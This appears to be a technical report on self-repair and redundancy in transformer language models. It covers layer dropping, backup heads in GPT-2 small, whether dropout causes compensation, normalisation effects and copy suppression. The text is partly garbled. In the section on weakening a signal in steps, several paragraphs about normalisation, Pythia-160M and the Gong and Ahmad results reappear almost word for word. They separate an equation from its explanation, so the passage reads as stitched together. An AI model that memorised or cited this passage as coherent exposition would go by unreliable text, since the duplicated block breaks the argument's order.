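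| Average share of layers skipped in training | Same rate in every layer, throughout training | Rate rises with depth and falls to zero by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.54% | −0.06% |
| 10% | +1.26% | +0.10% |
| 20% | +2.82% | +1.55% |

The second schedule lowers the rate of layer dropping to zero by the end of training. The model was still far better at early exit than models trained without layer dropping, so dropping layers early in training had a lasting effect on the weights. It roughly matched models trained at a constant rate, as long as both had skipped the same share of layers overall.

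The tolerance also depended on the kind of damage. Models that dropped only every other layer in training performed best when scattered layers were skipped but did not improve at early exit. Models whose drop rate rose with depth improved at early exit but performed less well when scattered layers were skipped.

These comparisons suggest that skip connections account for most of the tolerance to losing a single layer, and that training with layer dropping mainly adds tolerance to losing several. The added tolerance is strongest for the patterns of missing layers that occurred in training, which is evidence against the network spreading copies of the same signal evenly across its layers.

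### Whether a removable layer has a duplicate

A layer can be removable because other layers duplicate its computation, because later layers adjust when it is missing, or because it did little in the first place. Accuracy after deleting one layer could be the same in all three cases, but other measurements would differ.

| Measurement | Duplicated work | Later layers adjust | Layer did little |
|---|---|---|---|
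| Size of the layer's contribution to the output in the intact network | Large | Large | Small |
| Later layers' contributions after the layer is gone | Unchanged | Change to offset the loss | Unchanged |
| Damage from removing the layer after its copy or substitute is already gone | Large | Large | Small |

Removing several blocks together covers the last row. Korol and colleagues removed 20 blocks, and accuracy fell by 0.23%. If those blocks had looked unimportant only because they were copies of each other, removing all 20 would have removed every copy, and accuracy would have collapsed. So either the blocks did little, or the 34 remaining blocks could do the work of the removed ones.

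Removing several blocks at once from the ordinary residual network seems at first to suggest the opposite. Deleting a single block did almost no harm, but deleting ten together more than tripled the error. This could mean that the remaining blocks compensated when only one was missing, or only that each deletion slightly reduced the correct class's lead over the others. As with pairs of units, we can't tell from error rates which explanation is right.

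Veit and colleagues also swapped pairs of blocks instead of deleting them. The error rose smoothly as they shuffled more of the network, so the blocks are not fully interchangeable, but their order is surprisingly flexible. Swapping is a poor test for duplication. If one block always adds 1 to the first entry of the running total and another always adds 1 to the second, swapping them changes nothing, even though they do completely different things. A successful swap only shows that neither block depends much on what the other adds.

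Early exit, by contrast, rules out adjustment by later layers because none are run. After LayerSkip training, the first 16 layers of Llama 2 7B reached a perplexity of 8.12 on their own. Running the remaining 16 layers lowered it to 4.30, so they contributed useful computation that the first half had not done.

Measuring each layer's contribution directly would separate the cases more cleanly, but the removal studies did little of this. Belrose and colleagues came closest, comparing what each layer of Pythia added to the residual stream with the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. Every layer's addition pointed at least slightly toward lower loss at least 95% of the time, so the removable layers are unlikely to have been idle. The test doesn't show how much each layer helped, because even a very small addition in a useful direction passes it.

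In *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC*, Lee, Kang and Watanabe (2021) trained 24-layer transformers to recognise speech, with and without stochastic depth. They then compared the outputs of every pair of layers in each network, using a similarity measure that ignores differences a linear transformation could remove. Stochastic depth made the layers in the second half more similar to one another, and neighbouring layers became very similar. They attribute this to each layer having to behave much the same whether or not training has just skipped the layer before it.

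Lee and colleagues compared running totals, which include everything that earlier layers added. If the total is 10 before a layer and 10.1 after it, the two are similar because the layer added very little. So high similarity between neighbouring layers could easily mean that stochastic depth makes each late layer do less, rather than that the layers duplicate each other. To find copies, we would have to compare what the layers add, such as the 0.1 here and the amount the next layer adds.

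The study also shows how much the rest of the training matters. Pruning worked poorly when Lee and colleagues used neither stochastic depth nor an additional loss on intermediate layers, which serves much the same purpose as LayerSkip's early-exit loss. When they used both and gave the additional loss more weight than usual, they could delete the last 12 layers and match a 12-layer model trained from scratch, without further training. Fan and colleagues had found that deleting the last half of the layers was especially harmful, but they did not use such a loss.

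A rough calculation suggests why layer dropping might make late layers contribute less. It assumes that the four blocks, with survival probabilities of 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, can each supply any share of one signal, and that the output adds up the shares. The dropout penalty for each block, as for units, is its share squared times $(1-p_\ell)/p_\ell$, where $p_\ell$ is its survival probability. The total penalty is smallest when the blocks supply about 55%, 24%, 13% and 8% of the signal. The last block is then easy to remove, although nothing replaces the 8% that it supplied. With equal survival probabilities, each block would supply a quarter.

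Real blocks can't all compute the same signal, and each one takes the earlier ones' output as input, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But the calculation is consistent with the similarity that Lee and colleagues measured and with the improvement at early exit when the drop rate rises with depth. On this evidence, layer dropping makes layers easier to remove at least partly by making them do less, and none of these studies shows that it makes one layer repeat the work of another.

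## Self-repair in language models trained with and without dropout

Attention heads are a more promising place than whole layers to look for an effect of dropout, because GPT-2 small has backup heads, which compensate when other heads are removed. Other researchers have since found similar compensation in models trained without dropout.

### Where the dropout hypothesis came from

Most types of attention head that help GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The score fell by only 5%. They hypothesised that "this compensation phenomenon is caused by the use of dropout during training", which would have left the model "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They didn't test this, and they called for more work on its cause.

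The hypothesis was reasonable. GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1 (Liu, Bauer and Manning, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, 2025), and transformers often apply dropout to attention weights as well as to units. An attention weight is the share of a head's attention that goes to one earlier token. The name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. If training sets each weight to zero with probability 0.1, each name mover fails to copy the name 10% of the time, and at least one of the three fails 27% of the time. Another head that could supply the name would often be useful.

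But dropout would disable all three name movers together only one time in 1,000, and losing all three lowered the model's score by just 5%. If dropout produced the backups, they protected the model against much more damage than it usually faced in training.

In a footnote to the same paper, Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They thought training was unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts and more likely to select parts that overlap on a narrow set of inputs. For example, two heads could do the same thing in sentences about Mary and John but different things in other text. Rushing and Nanda later found some support for this. On a broader range of text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model too. Heads that are already useful in the intact model could easily develop without dropout. Dropout might still explain why they copy names in the Mary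 and John sentences when the name movers are removed.

### Compensation without dropout

An informal test described in a forum comment looked for compensation in GPT-Neo, an open language model trained without dropout. The input was ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. Induction heads help predict the repeated tokens because they find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads.

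Removing one of the four heads made the model's predictions worse, while removing any of the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three made the predictions worse. The experimenter had the impression that models trained without dropout also compensate, but less than models trained with it.

This is very weak evidence. It comes from four heads and artificial text. The comment gives no matching measurement from a model trained with dropout, so it can't show that the effect is smaller without dropout. Heads in the same layer can't adjust to each other's removal, so any adjustment must have happened in later layers.

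Heads can change from harmful to helpful even if their contributions stay the same. Suppose the ideal total push toward the right token is 5, the first head supplies 5, and the other three supply 2 between them. The intact total of 7 makes the model overconfident, so removing the three heads helps. Without the first head, the total is only 2, and removing the other three lowers it to 0, which is worse.

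McGrath and colleagues provided much better evidence, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. Its design followed Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured the logit of the intact model's top answer.

They then removed one layer at a time by resample ablation, using values from 15 other prompts. After each removal, they recalculated the direct effects of all later layers and added up the changes.

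In their detailed examples, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more to the answer. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. This looks similar to what happened in GPT-2 small, where particular heads took over.

Across all prompts, recovery was strongest when a middle attention layer was removed. Changes in later layers then restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the final logit by only about 0.3. Recovery was incomplete for every layer after layer 13.

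The paper also reports that, for layer 23, the size of the direct effect explains 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the logit the later layers restored. If every loss of 1 produced a response of exactly 0.7, the direct effect would explain 100% of the variation, but the later layers would still have restored 70% of the loss.

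Layer 23 is also a poor example of one part taking over from another, because almost all of the response there came from MLP layers that had been suppressing the preferred answer and now suppressed it less. Attention layers accounted for more of the response earlier in the network.

Self-repair also did little to offset the removal of one of the earliest layers. The logit still dropped by a large amount, even though the layer had almost no direct effect on it, because later layers depended on the layer's output.

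McGrath and colleagues disproved the claim that self-repair requires dropout, though they describe this more broadly as disproving the dropout hypothesis. They studied a different model on a different task and removed whole attention layers, so we can't infer from their result what produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Their finding puzzled them, because protecting against damage that never happens seems to waste parameters. They speculate that training might sometimes break parts of the network by itself, which would act as a kind of natural dropout.

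### How common self-repair is on ordinary text

Sentences with two names and prompts about facts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text from The Pile, a large and varied collection of documents. They removed one head at a time from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for Pythia and the two smaller GPT-2 models. Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

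Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in models of different sizes and families, including models trained with and without dropout. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, while Pythia's public training configuration sets dropout to zero, and the developers of the original LLaMA models don't report using any. Self-repair is therefore not limited to one circuit in GPT-2 small or to models trained with dropout.

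The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. The amount of repair varied a lot from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later changes more than made up for the loss, and the model predicted the token better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

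Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "late heads recover 70% of their direct effect". The 70% from the Chinchilla-type model is an average for certain layers on factual prompts and is not constant across models. They also warn against expressing self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and removing it raises the logit by 0.05, self-repair is 0.06, or 600%, even though the logit barely changed.

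Rushing and Nanda informally observe that later parts of a model don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token. If they are right, tests on GPT-Neo's induction heads were less likely to find compensation than tests on some other heads.

In Pythia-1B, self-repair occurred even when heads in the last layer were damaged. No head or MLP runs after them to take over their role, so only the final normalisation step could have responded. That step responds to damage however the model was trained, so dropout isn't needed to explain this share of self-repair.

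### Dropout could still contribute

Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but dropout could still increase it. For example, a model trained without dropout might restore 50% of a lost logit, while an otherwise identical model trained with dropout might restore 70%. Studying only models trained without dropout would not reveal such a difference.

Comparing existing model families doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in much more than dropout.

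| Models | Dropout in pretraining | Part removed | Test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | 0.1 | Three heads together | Sentences with two names |
| Chinchilla-type, 7B (McGrath and colleagues) | None | One layer | Factual prompts |
| GPT-2 (Rushing and Nanda) | 0.1 | One head | The Pile |
| Pythia (Rushing and Nanda) | None | One head | The Pile |
| Llama-7B (Rushing and Nanda) | None reported | One head | The Pile |

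Rushing and Nanda used the same method on all their models, but their comparison still can't isolate the effect of dropout. The test text comes from The Pile, which was used to train Pythia but not GPT-2. Pythia's heads might well have larger direct effects on text like its training data, which would leave more to repair.

The architectures also differ. In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP can't respond when a head in the same layer is missing. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after the heads and can respond. GPT-2's last-layer heads could therefore show more self-repair than Pythia's even if both models had trained with the same amount of dropout.

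### Dropout is now uncommon in pretraining

Whether dropout contributes matters mainly for older models, because developers now use much less of it. Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout with a rate of 0.5. According to Liu and colleagues, the original transformer of 2017 used 0.3, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 0.1, and newer open models such as LLaMA report none. (The 0.3 applies to the larger version of the original transformer. The base version used 0.1.)

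Dropout mainly prevents overfitting, and large language models have little opportunity to overfit. They usually go through their training text only once (single-epoch training), so they gain little by memorising it. An image classifier trained on the same photographs hundreds of times benefits much more from dropout.

Liu and colleagues describe a trend but don't count how many developers follow it. A model may also have been trained with dropout even if its report doesn't mention it. One exception to the trend is Phi-2, a small language model from 2023. Microsoft's configuration for it lists a dropout rate of 0.1 on what each layer adds to the residual stream. But if a model was trained entirely without dropout, dropout can't explain any of its self-repair.

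### Matched models with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of language models trained with and without dropout. They used BERT, which fills in masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. Within each comparison, they kept the design and training data the same and changed the dropout in the attention and MLP blocks. They trained BERT with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and Pythia mainly with 0 and 0.3. They also tried early dropout, which switches dropout off after the first 35% of training.

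The models performed best with no dropout at all:

- Both BERT and Pythia predicted held-out text better.
- Pythia was better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on a test covering 67 grammatical phenomena.
- BERT answered questions about a passage better after further training on that task, and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Early dropout was also worse than none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

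If dropout made a model spend some of its capacity on copies, we would expect the model to perform worse. But the models with dropout also learned more slowly, which could explain their worse performance even if they contained no copies.

The editing experiments are more relevant to redundancy. Liu and colleagues tried to replace facts in the BERT models with false ones, as if teaching a model that the capital of France is Rome. They trained each edit on several phrasings of the fact and tested it on other phrasings. If a model stores a fact in several places, an edit that changes only one of them might fail.

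The experiments used two editing methods. MEND trains a small extra network to turn an ordinary training update into a targeted change to the model's weights, which should alter the chosen fact and leave others alone. ReFT adjusts the activations at a few layers without changing the weights. With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded slightly but reliably more often in the model trained without dropout. ReFT showed no significant difference between the models trained with and without dropout.

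Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store "multiple independent copies of facts". They didn't look for these copies, and distributed coding could produce the same result. Suppose two copies of a fact each add 2 to the logit for "Paris". An edit that redirects one copy to "Rome" leaves both answers with 2, so it doesn't reliably change the answer. Suppose instead that 40 units each add 0.1 to "Paris". An edit that redirects 20 of them also leaves both answers with 2, although no unit holds a full copy of the fact.

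It's also possible that MEND simply works better on a better language model. The ReFT result isn't strong evidence against copies either. ReFT adjusts activations at several depths, including a late layer, so it could override the answer no matter how many earlier parts had stored it.

Independent copies of a fact protect a model against damage only if it can use more than one of them to answer the same question. Liu and colleagues point out that a model might build separate representations of a fact for different phrasings, which could then disagree. If each phrasing relies on its own copy, removing one copy damages the answers to that phrasing, and the other copies do not compensate.

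Liu and colleagues did not remove heads or layers from any of these models. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of self-repair in two language models that differ only in ordinary dropout. The matched experiments with layer dropping measured how much worse the models predicted with layers missing, but not whether later parts compensated.

The missing experiment looks feasible, because Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models and Rushing and Nanda's method already works on Pythia. However, the model trained with dropout predicts text less well, so its heads may have smaller direct effects and leave less to repair. A fair test would compare heads with similar direct effects, ideally in models with similar loss. It would also need several training runs for each dropout rate, because self-repair varies a lot between heads.

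### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

A more recent finding suggests that dropout might reduce one form of compensation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the other layers add. The similarity is negative when two layers' additions point in opposing directions.

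In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average similarity between the additions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, which means that if the two additions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't cancel each other like this, and the pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

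Patrawala and colleagues showed that layers in Llama 3.1 8B respond to the layer before them by changing how much of one layer's contribution reached the next. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output often shifted towards the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. The same layer can therefore counteract the previous layer's contribution in the intact model and partly replace it when it is missing. The researchers caution that the replacement might come from a separate mechanism, because removing a contribution puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

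They suggest that the pattern may be absent in GPT-2 and Phi because of the models' architecture, and note that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout blocks after its attention and MLP layers. If dropout does suppress the pattern, it would remove a source of self-repair, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues proposed.

The link is doubtful for Phi, because a dropout block does nothing when its rate is zero. Microsoft's configuration for Phi-3-mini sets the dropout rates for attention, embeddings and the residual stream to zero. The configuration for Phi-4-mini, a smaller relative of Phi-4, also lists zero for embeddings and the residual stream. Phi-2 has a nonzero rate, but Patrawala and colleagues cite the technical reports for Phi-3 and Phi-4. These settings aren't conclusive, because pretraining could have used different rates from those listed for the released models. But if Phi-3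 and Phi-4 were trained without dropout, dropout can't explain why they lack the pattern.

That would leave GPT-2 as the only example, and GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways, including the amount of training. In OLMo 7B, the pattern had not clearly appeared after 5% of training and began to show only at 21%, after about half a trillion tokens. GPT-2 was trained on a far smaller collection of text, so it may not have trained enough to develop the pattern. This wouldn't explain Phi, which trained on much more text.

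The dropout penalty offers limited theoretical support for the link. Suppose the residual stream needs a contribution of 0.7. One layer could add 0.7, or one could add 1 and the next could subtract 0.3. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the penalty is the sum of the squared contributions divided by 9, which is 0.054 for the single contribution and 0.121 for the opposing pair. Dropout therefore seems to discourage opposing contributions quite strongly.

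However, this assumes that the second layer always subtracts 0.3, even when dropout has removed the first layer's contribution. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the second layer adjusted to what the first had added. If it subtracts 30% of whatever dropout leaves of the first layer's contribution, the penalty for the pair falls to about 0.066, only slightly above the penalty for the single contribution. Dropout would then do little to discourage the opposition that Patrawala and colleagues observed.

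## What self-repair is made of

Self-repair is the gap between the direct effect that a model loses with a head and the drop in its output. To see what fills the gap, Rushing and Nanda split it into three terms:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h}\Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m}\Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}}$$

The first sum adds the changes in direct effect of all later attention heads $h$, and the second adds those of all later MLP layers $m$. The last term is the remainder, which the paper attributes to the final normalisation. The first sum rises when a head starts to supply the missing answer, but also when a head stops suppressing the answer. The split therefore shows where the change happens, but not whether any component computes the same signal as the removed one.

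### Normalisation amplifies what remains

Just before it produces logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

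The first term is the gain from amplifying the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. The stream has length 50, and the head contributes 1 of that in the same direction as the rest. Without the head the length is 49, so $S/S'$ is 50/49, or about 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, whereas removing the direct effect alone would change it by $-0.5$. The difference of 0.19 is self-repair. It is nearly 40% of the direct effect, although no later head or unit has changed its output.

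The amplification depends heavily on this alignment. If the head's contribution had been at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it would have shortened the stream by only 0.01 and barely amplified what remained. Rushing and Nanda suggest that alignment is common because, when one head strongly predicts the right token, other parts of the model are usually predicting it too.

They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. The formula allows this, since a ratio of 1.06 in the example above would raise the logit by 0.07.

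Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. There are good reasons not to rely on this number. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, which raises the average wherever negative shares are common. For example, two tokens with shares of 60% and −60% average 30% with the cap and zero without it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, rather than of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair of 0.5, the two versions give 0.3 and 0.15. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

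The share explained by normalisation also depends on what the experimenter does to the head. Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judge statements true or false, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units they checked, one in each of three models. But they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, and replacing a signal does not necessarily shorten the stream. The stream grew in some of their strongest interventions. They accept that normalisation contributes when researchers delete a signal.

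Gong and colleagues tested how much of self-repair comes from normalisation by removing the name mover heads of GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation at its values from the intact model. The backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual growth in importance. Normalisation therefore accounts for some self-repair, and for all of it when the damaged head is in Pythia's last layer, but not for most of what the backup heads do. The repair that comes from normalisation is not redundant computation, because no part of the model computes the missing signal.

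### Opposition that disappears with its target

Removing a part can also stop a later part from subtracting from the output. In the toy network, the counterweight subtracts 0.7 of whatever the earlier part adds, so removing the earlier part lowered the output by only 0.3 instead of 1, although nothing replaced it. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure. The subtraction stops only if the counterweight depends on the earlier part. If a third part controlled both, the counterweight would still subtract 0.7 after the removal, and the output would fall by the full 1.

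McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to single units by removing a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looking at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. The unit that repaired the most usually had a negative direct effect before the head was removed and a less negative one after. The layer as a whole almost always had a positive direct effect on the right token, so its total did not show this opposition.

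A few units produced much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 units in each MLP layer, the top unit alone made up for 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the largest of 11,008 noisy changes will nearly always be positive. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the units change by small amounts that mostly cancel, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

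The units that responded also varied between prompts. No unit ranked among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16% of the tokens. This fits with different units suppressing different words, and is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of spare units that exists to replace the head.

### Weakening a signal in steps

The experiments by Ahmad and colleagues give the clearest view of such opposition. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model, one or two units (the core) carry between 53% and 57% of the verdict on whether a statement is true. They changed the core's signal in steps and, at each step, measured how much of the right verdict depended on a given later unit. Their result is a straight line:

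$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect on it was positive. The formula allows this, since a ratio of 1.06 in the example above would raise the logit by 0.07.

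Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, which raises the average wherever negative shares are common. For example, two tokens with shares of 60% and −60% average 30% with the cap and zero without it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and self-repair of 0.5, the two versions give 0.3 and 0.15. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

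The share of self-repair that normalisation explains also depends on how the experimenter intervenes on the head. Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judge statements true or false, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units they checked, one in each of three models. But they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. In some of their strongest interventions, the norm grew. They accept that normalisation contributes when researchers delete a signal.

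Gong and colleagues tested whether normalisation explains self-repair by removing the name mover heads of GPT-2 small while holding the normalisation at its values from the intact model. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Normalisation therefore accounts for some self-repair, and for all of it when the damaged head is in Pythia's last layer, but not for most of the backup heads' growth. The repair that normalisation does account for is not redundant computation, because no part of the model computes the missing signal.

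As before, the dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core is intact, 0 when its signal is gone, and −1 when it carries the signal of the opposite verdict. As the core weakens, the later unit contributes more if the slope $\gamma$ is negative and less if it is positive, which adds to the damage.

Of 81 later units and similar directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. This ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units and directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

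The fitted line for one late unit in Qwen has an own term of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The unit therefore opposes the right verdict by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core's signal is deleted (a dose of zero), and by 0.63 when the core carries the opposite signal. Deleting the signal produces 1.16 of apparent repair, but the unit still pushes toward the wrong verdict. The fitted lines for the featured units in the other three models are also negative at a dose of zero.

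Most of these units do support the right verdict at more extreme doses, but only after the core has begun to support the wrong one. They are still pushing against the core, which means they now push toward the right verdict without computing anything about whether the statement is true, so this isn't redundancy under any reasonable definition.

At doses from −1 to −7, these units restored only 6% to 11% of the lost verdict in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They restored 11% to 27% in versions of the same models without instruction tuning, so pretraining had already produced the pattern.

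### Copy suppression in the name task

GPT-2 small has this kind of opposition in the circuit where backup heads got their name. Two late heads lower the score of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), in *Copy Suppression*. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, this head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. When the name movers raise the score of "Mary", the head lowers it. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so the head suppresses it less, and the score recovers part of the loss.

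Ahmad and colleagues repeated their stepwise experiment on this circuit. They used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was the right answer, and weakened two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they could respond.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope | Reliably below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
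| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

The seven reliable slopes add up to 1.25, of which the copy-suppression head, L10H7, contributes 71% and the five backups together contribute 24%. These percentages are only rough shares of the repair, because the heads affect each other and their effects overlap. L11H10, for example, responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. Its response was curved when Ahmad and colleagues weakened only the name movers, but followed a straight line with a slope of −0.27 when they weakened L10H7 as well. Still, the comparison suggests that reduced opposition contributed more to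 the response than extra copying by the backups.

The third name mover, L10H0, also responded to the loss of the other two, about as strongly as a typical backup does, so the line between name movers and backups is evidently not sharp.

### Heads that matter more once others are gone

Real backups have to do more than relax. Gong and colleagues looked for them by asking how much each head's importance grows after the removal of a chosen set of heads $S$. They call the method conditional co-ablation, and its score for a head $u$ is

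$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_u\big)$$

$z_0$ is the intact model's logits, and the other subscripts list the heads that are missing. $\mathcal{E}$ is a squared size that gives more weight to changes in the logits of likely tokens. The first term is the effect of removing $u$ when $S$ is already gone, and the second is the effect of removing $u$ alone.

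We can test this score on the two-part toy networks from the start of the report, using a plain squared size. A backup that matters only once A is removed scores $1 - 0 = 1$. A counterweight that subtracts 0.7 of whatever A adds scores $0 - 0.49 = -0.49$, because it subtracts nothing once A is removed. A duplicate feeding a step that takes the larger value also scores 1. A high score is therefore evidence against simple opposition, but it doesn't distinguish a backup from a duplicate.

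On the name task, with the three name movers removed, ranking heads by the score identified the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, hardly better than guessing. Ranking them by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.76, so most of the improvement came from subtracting each head's original importance.

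Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. The ranking placed four of them in the top eight and six in the top twenty, so it separates backups from the other candidates less cleanly than an AUC of 0.94 might suggest.

Gong and colleagues ran a convincing control for this experiment. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

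### What joint removal can show

The score is closely related to the older test of removing parts together. If removing A changes the output by $d_A$, removing B changes it by $d_B$ and removing both changes it by $d_{AB}$, the interaction between them is $d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$. Gong and colleagues proved that removing a set of heads changes another head's effect by the sum of all that head's interactions with the set, including those among three or more heads. Keeping only the interactions between pairs lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.93, so the backups respond mostly to the removal of individual name movers rather than to a combination of all three.

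Opposition can produce a large interaction just as redundancy can. Researchers usually read one as a sign of redundancy, as with the extra damage from removing the name movers and their backups together. In the toy network with a counterweight, removing A changes the output by −0.3, removing B changes it by +0.7, and removing both changes it by −0.3. The separate changes add up to +0.4, so removing both leaves the output 0.7 lower than the separate changes would together, although neither part can replace the other.

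In the toy case, removing B alone shows whether it is a counterweight, because removing a counterweight improves the output. The eight backups in GPT-2 small together already pushed toward the right name in the intact model. Their combined direct effect roughly tripled after the name movers were removed, and opposition alone can't explain that increase.

Freezing, which separates backups from duplicates, also supports the growth score. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth scores at their outputs from before the removal lowered the model's score on the task by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing the top eight heads ranked only by their effects after the removal lowered it by just 0.03. So the changes in the high-growth heads' outputs were helping the model do the task.

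Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backup heads began to copy the name. This intervention is crude because it is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, so it also removes what the name movers write. But the result suggests that the backup heads can copy the name using the same information as the name movers, and that something written in between, quite possibly by the name movers, normally suppresses this copying.

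Evidence outside this circuit is much weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with repair measured by freezing heads one at a time, in twelve test cases covering four kinds of attention head. The two measures agreed in direction in eleven cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score is only a weak indicator of which heads do the repair.

### A slope and a backup can be the same thing

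Two descriptions of the same heads seem incompatible. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the name movers fail, while Ahmad and colleagues see only the release of a coupling that was already there.

A single line fits both sets of findings. Let $A$ be the strength of the name movers, from 1 when they are intact to 0 when they are gone, and let the backups' combined direct effect be

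$$B = 1.68 - 1.11A$$

This line gives the 0.57 and the 1.68 that Gong and colleagues measured, and its slope is constant and negative, as Ahmad and colleagues claim. The backups supply more of the right name whenever the name movers supply less, without any switch. With the name movers at half strength, the line predicts a contribution of about 1.13, whereas a switch triggered only by their complete failure would still give 0.57.

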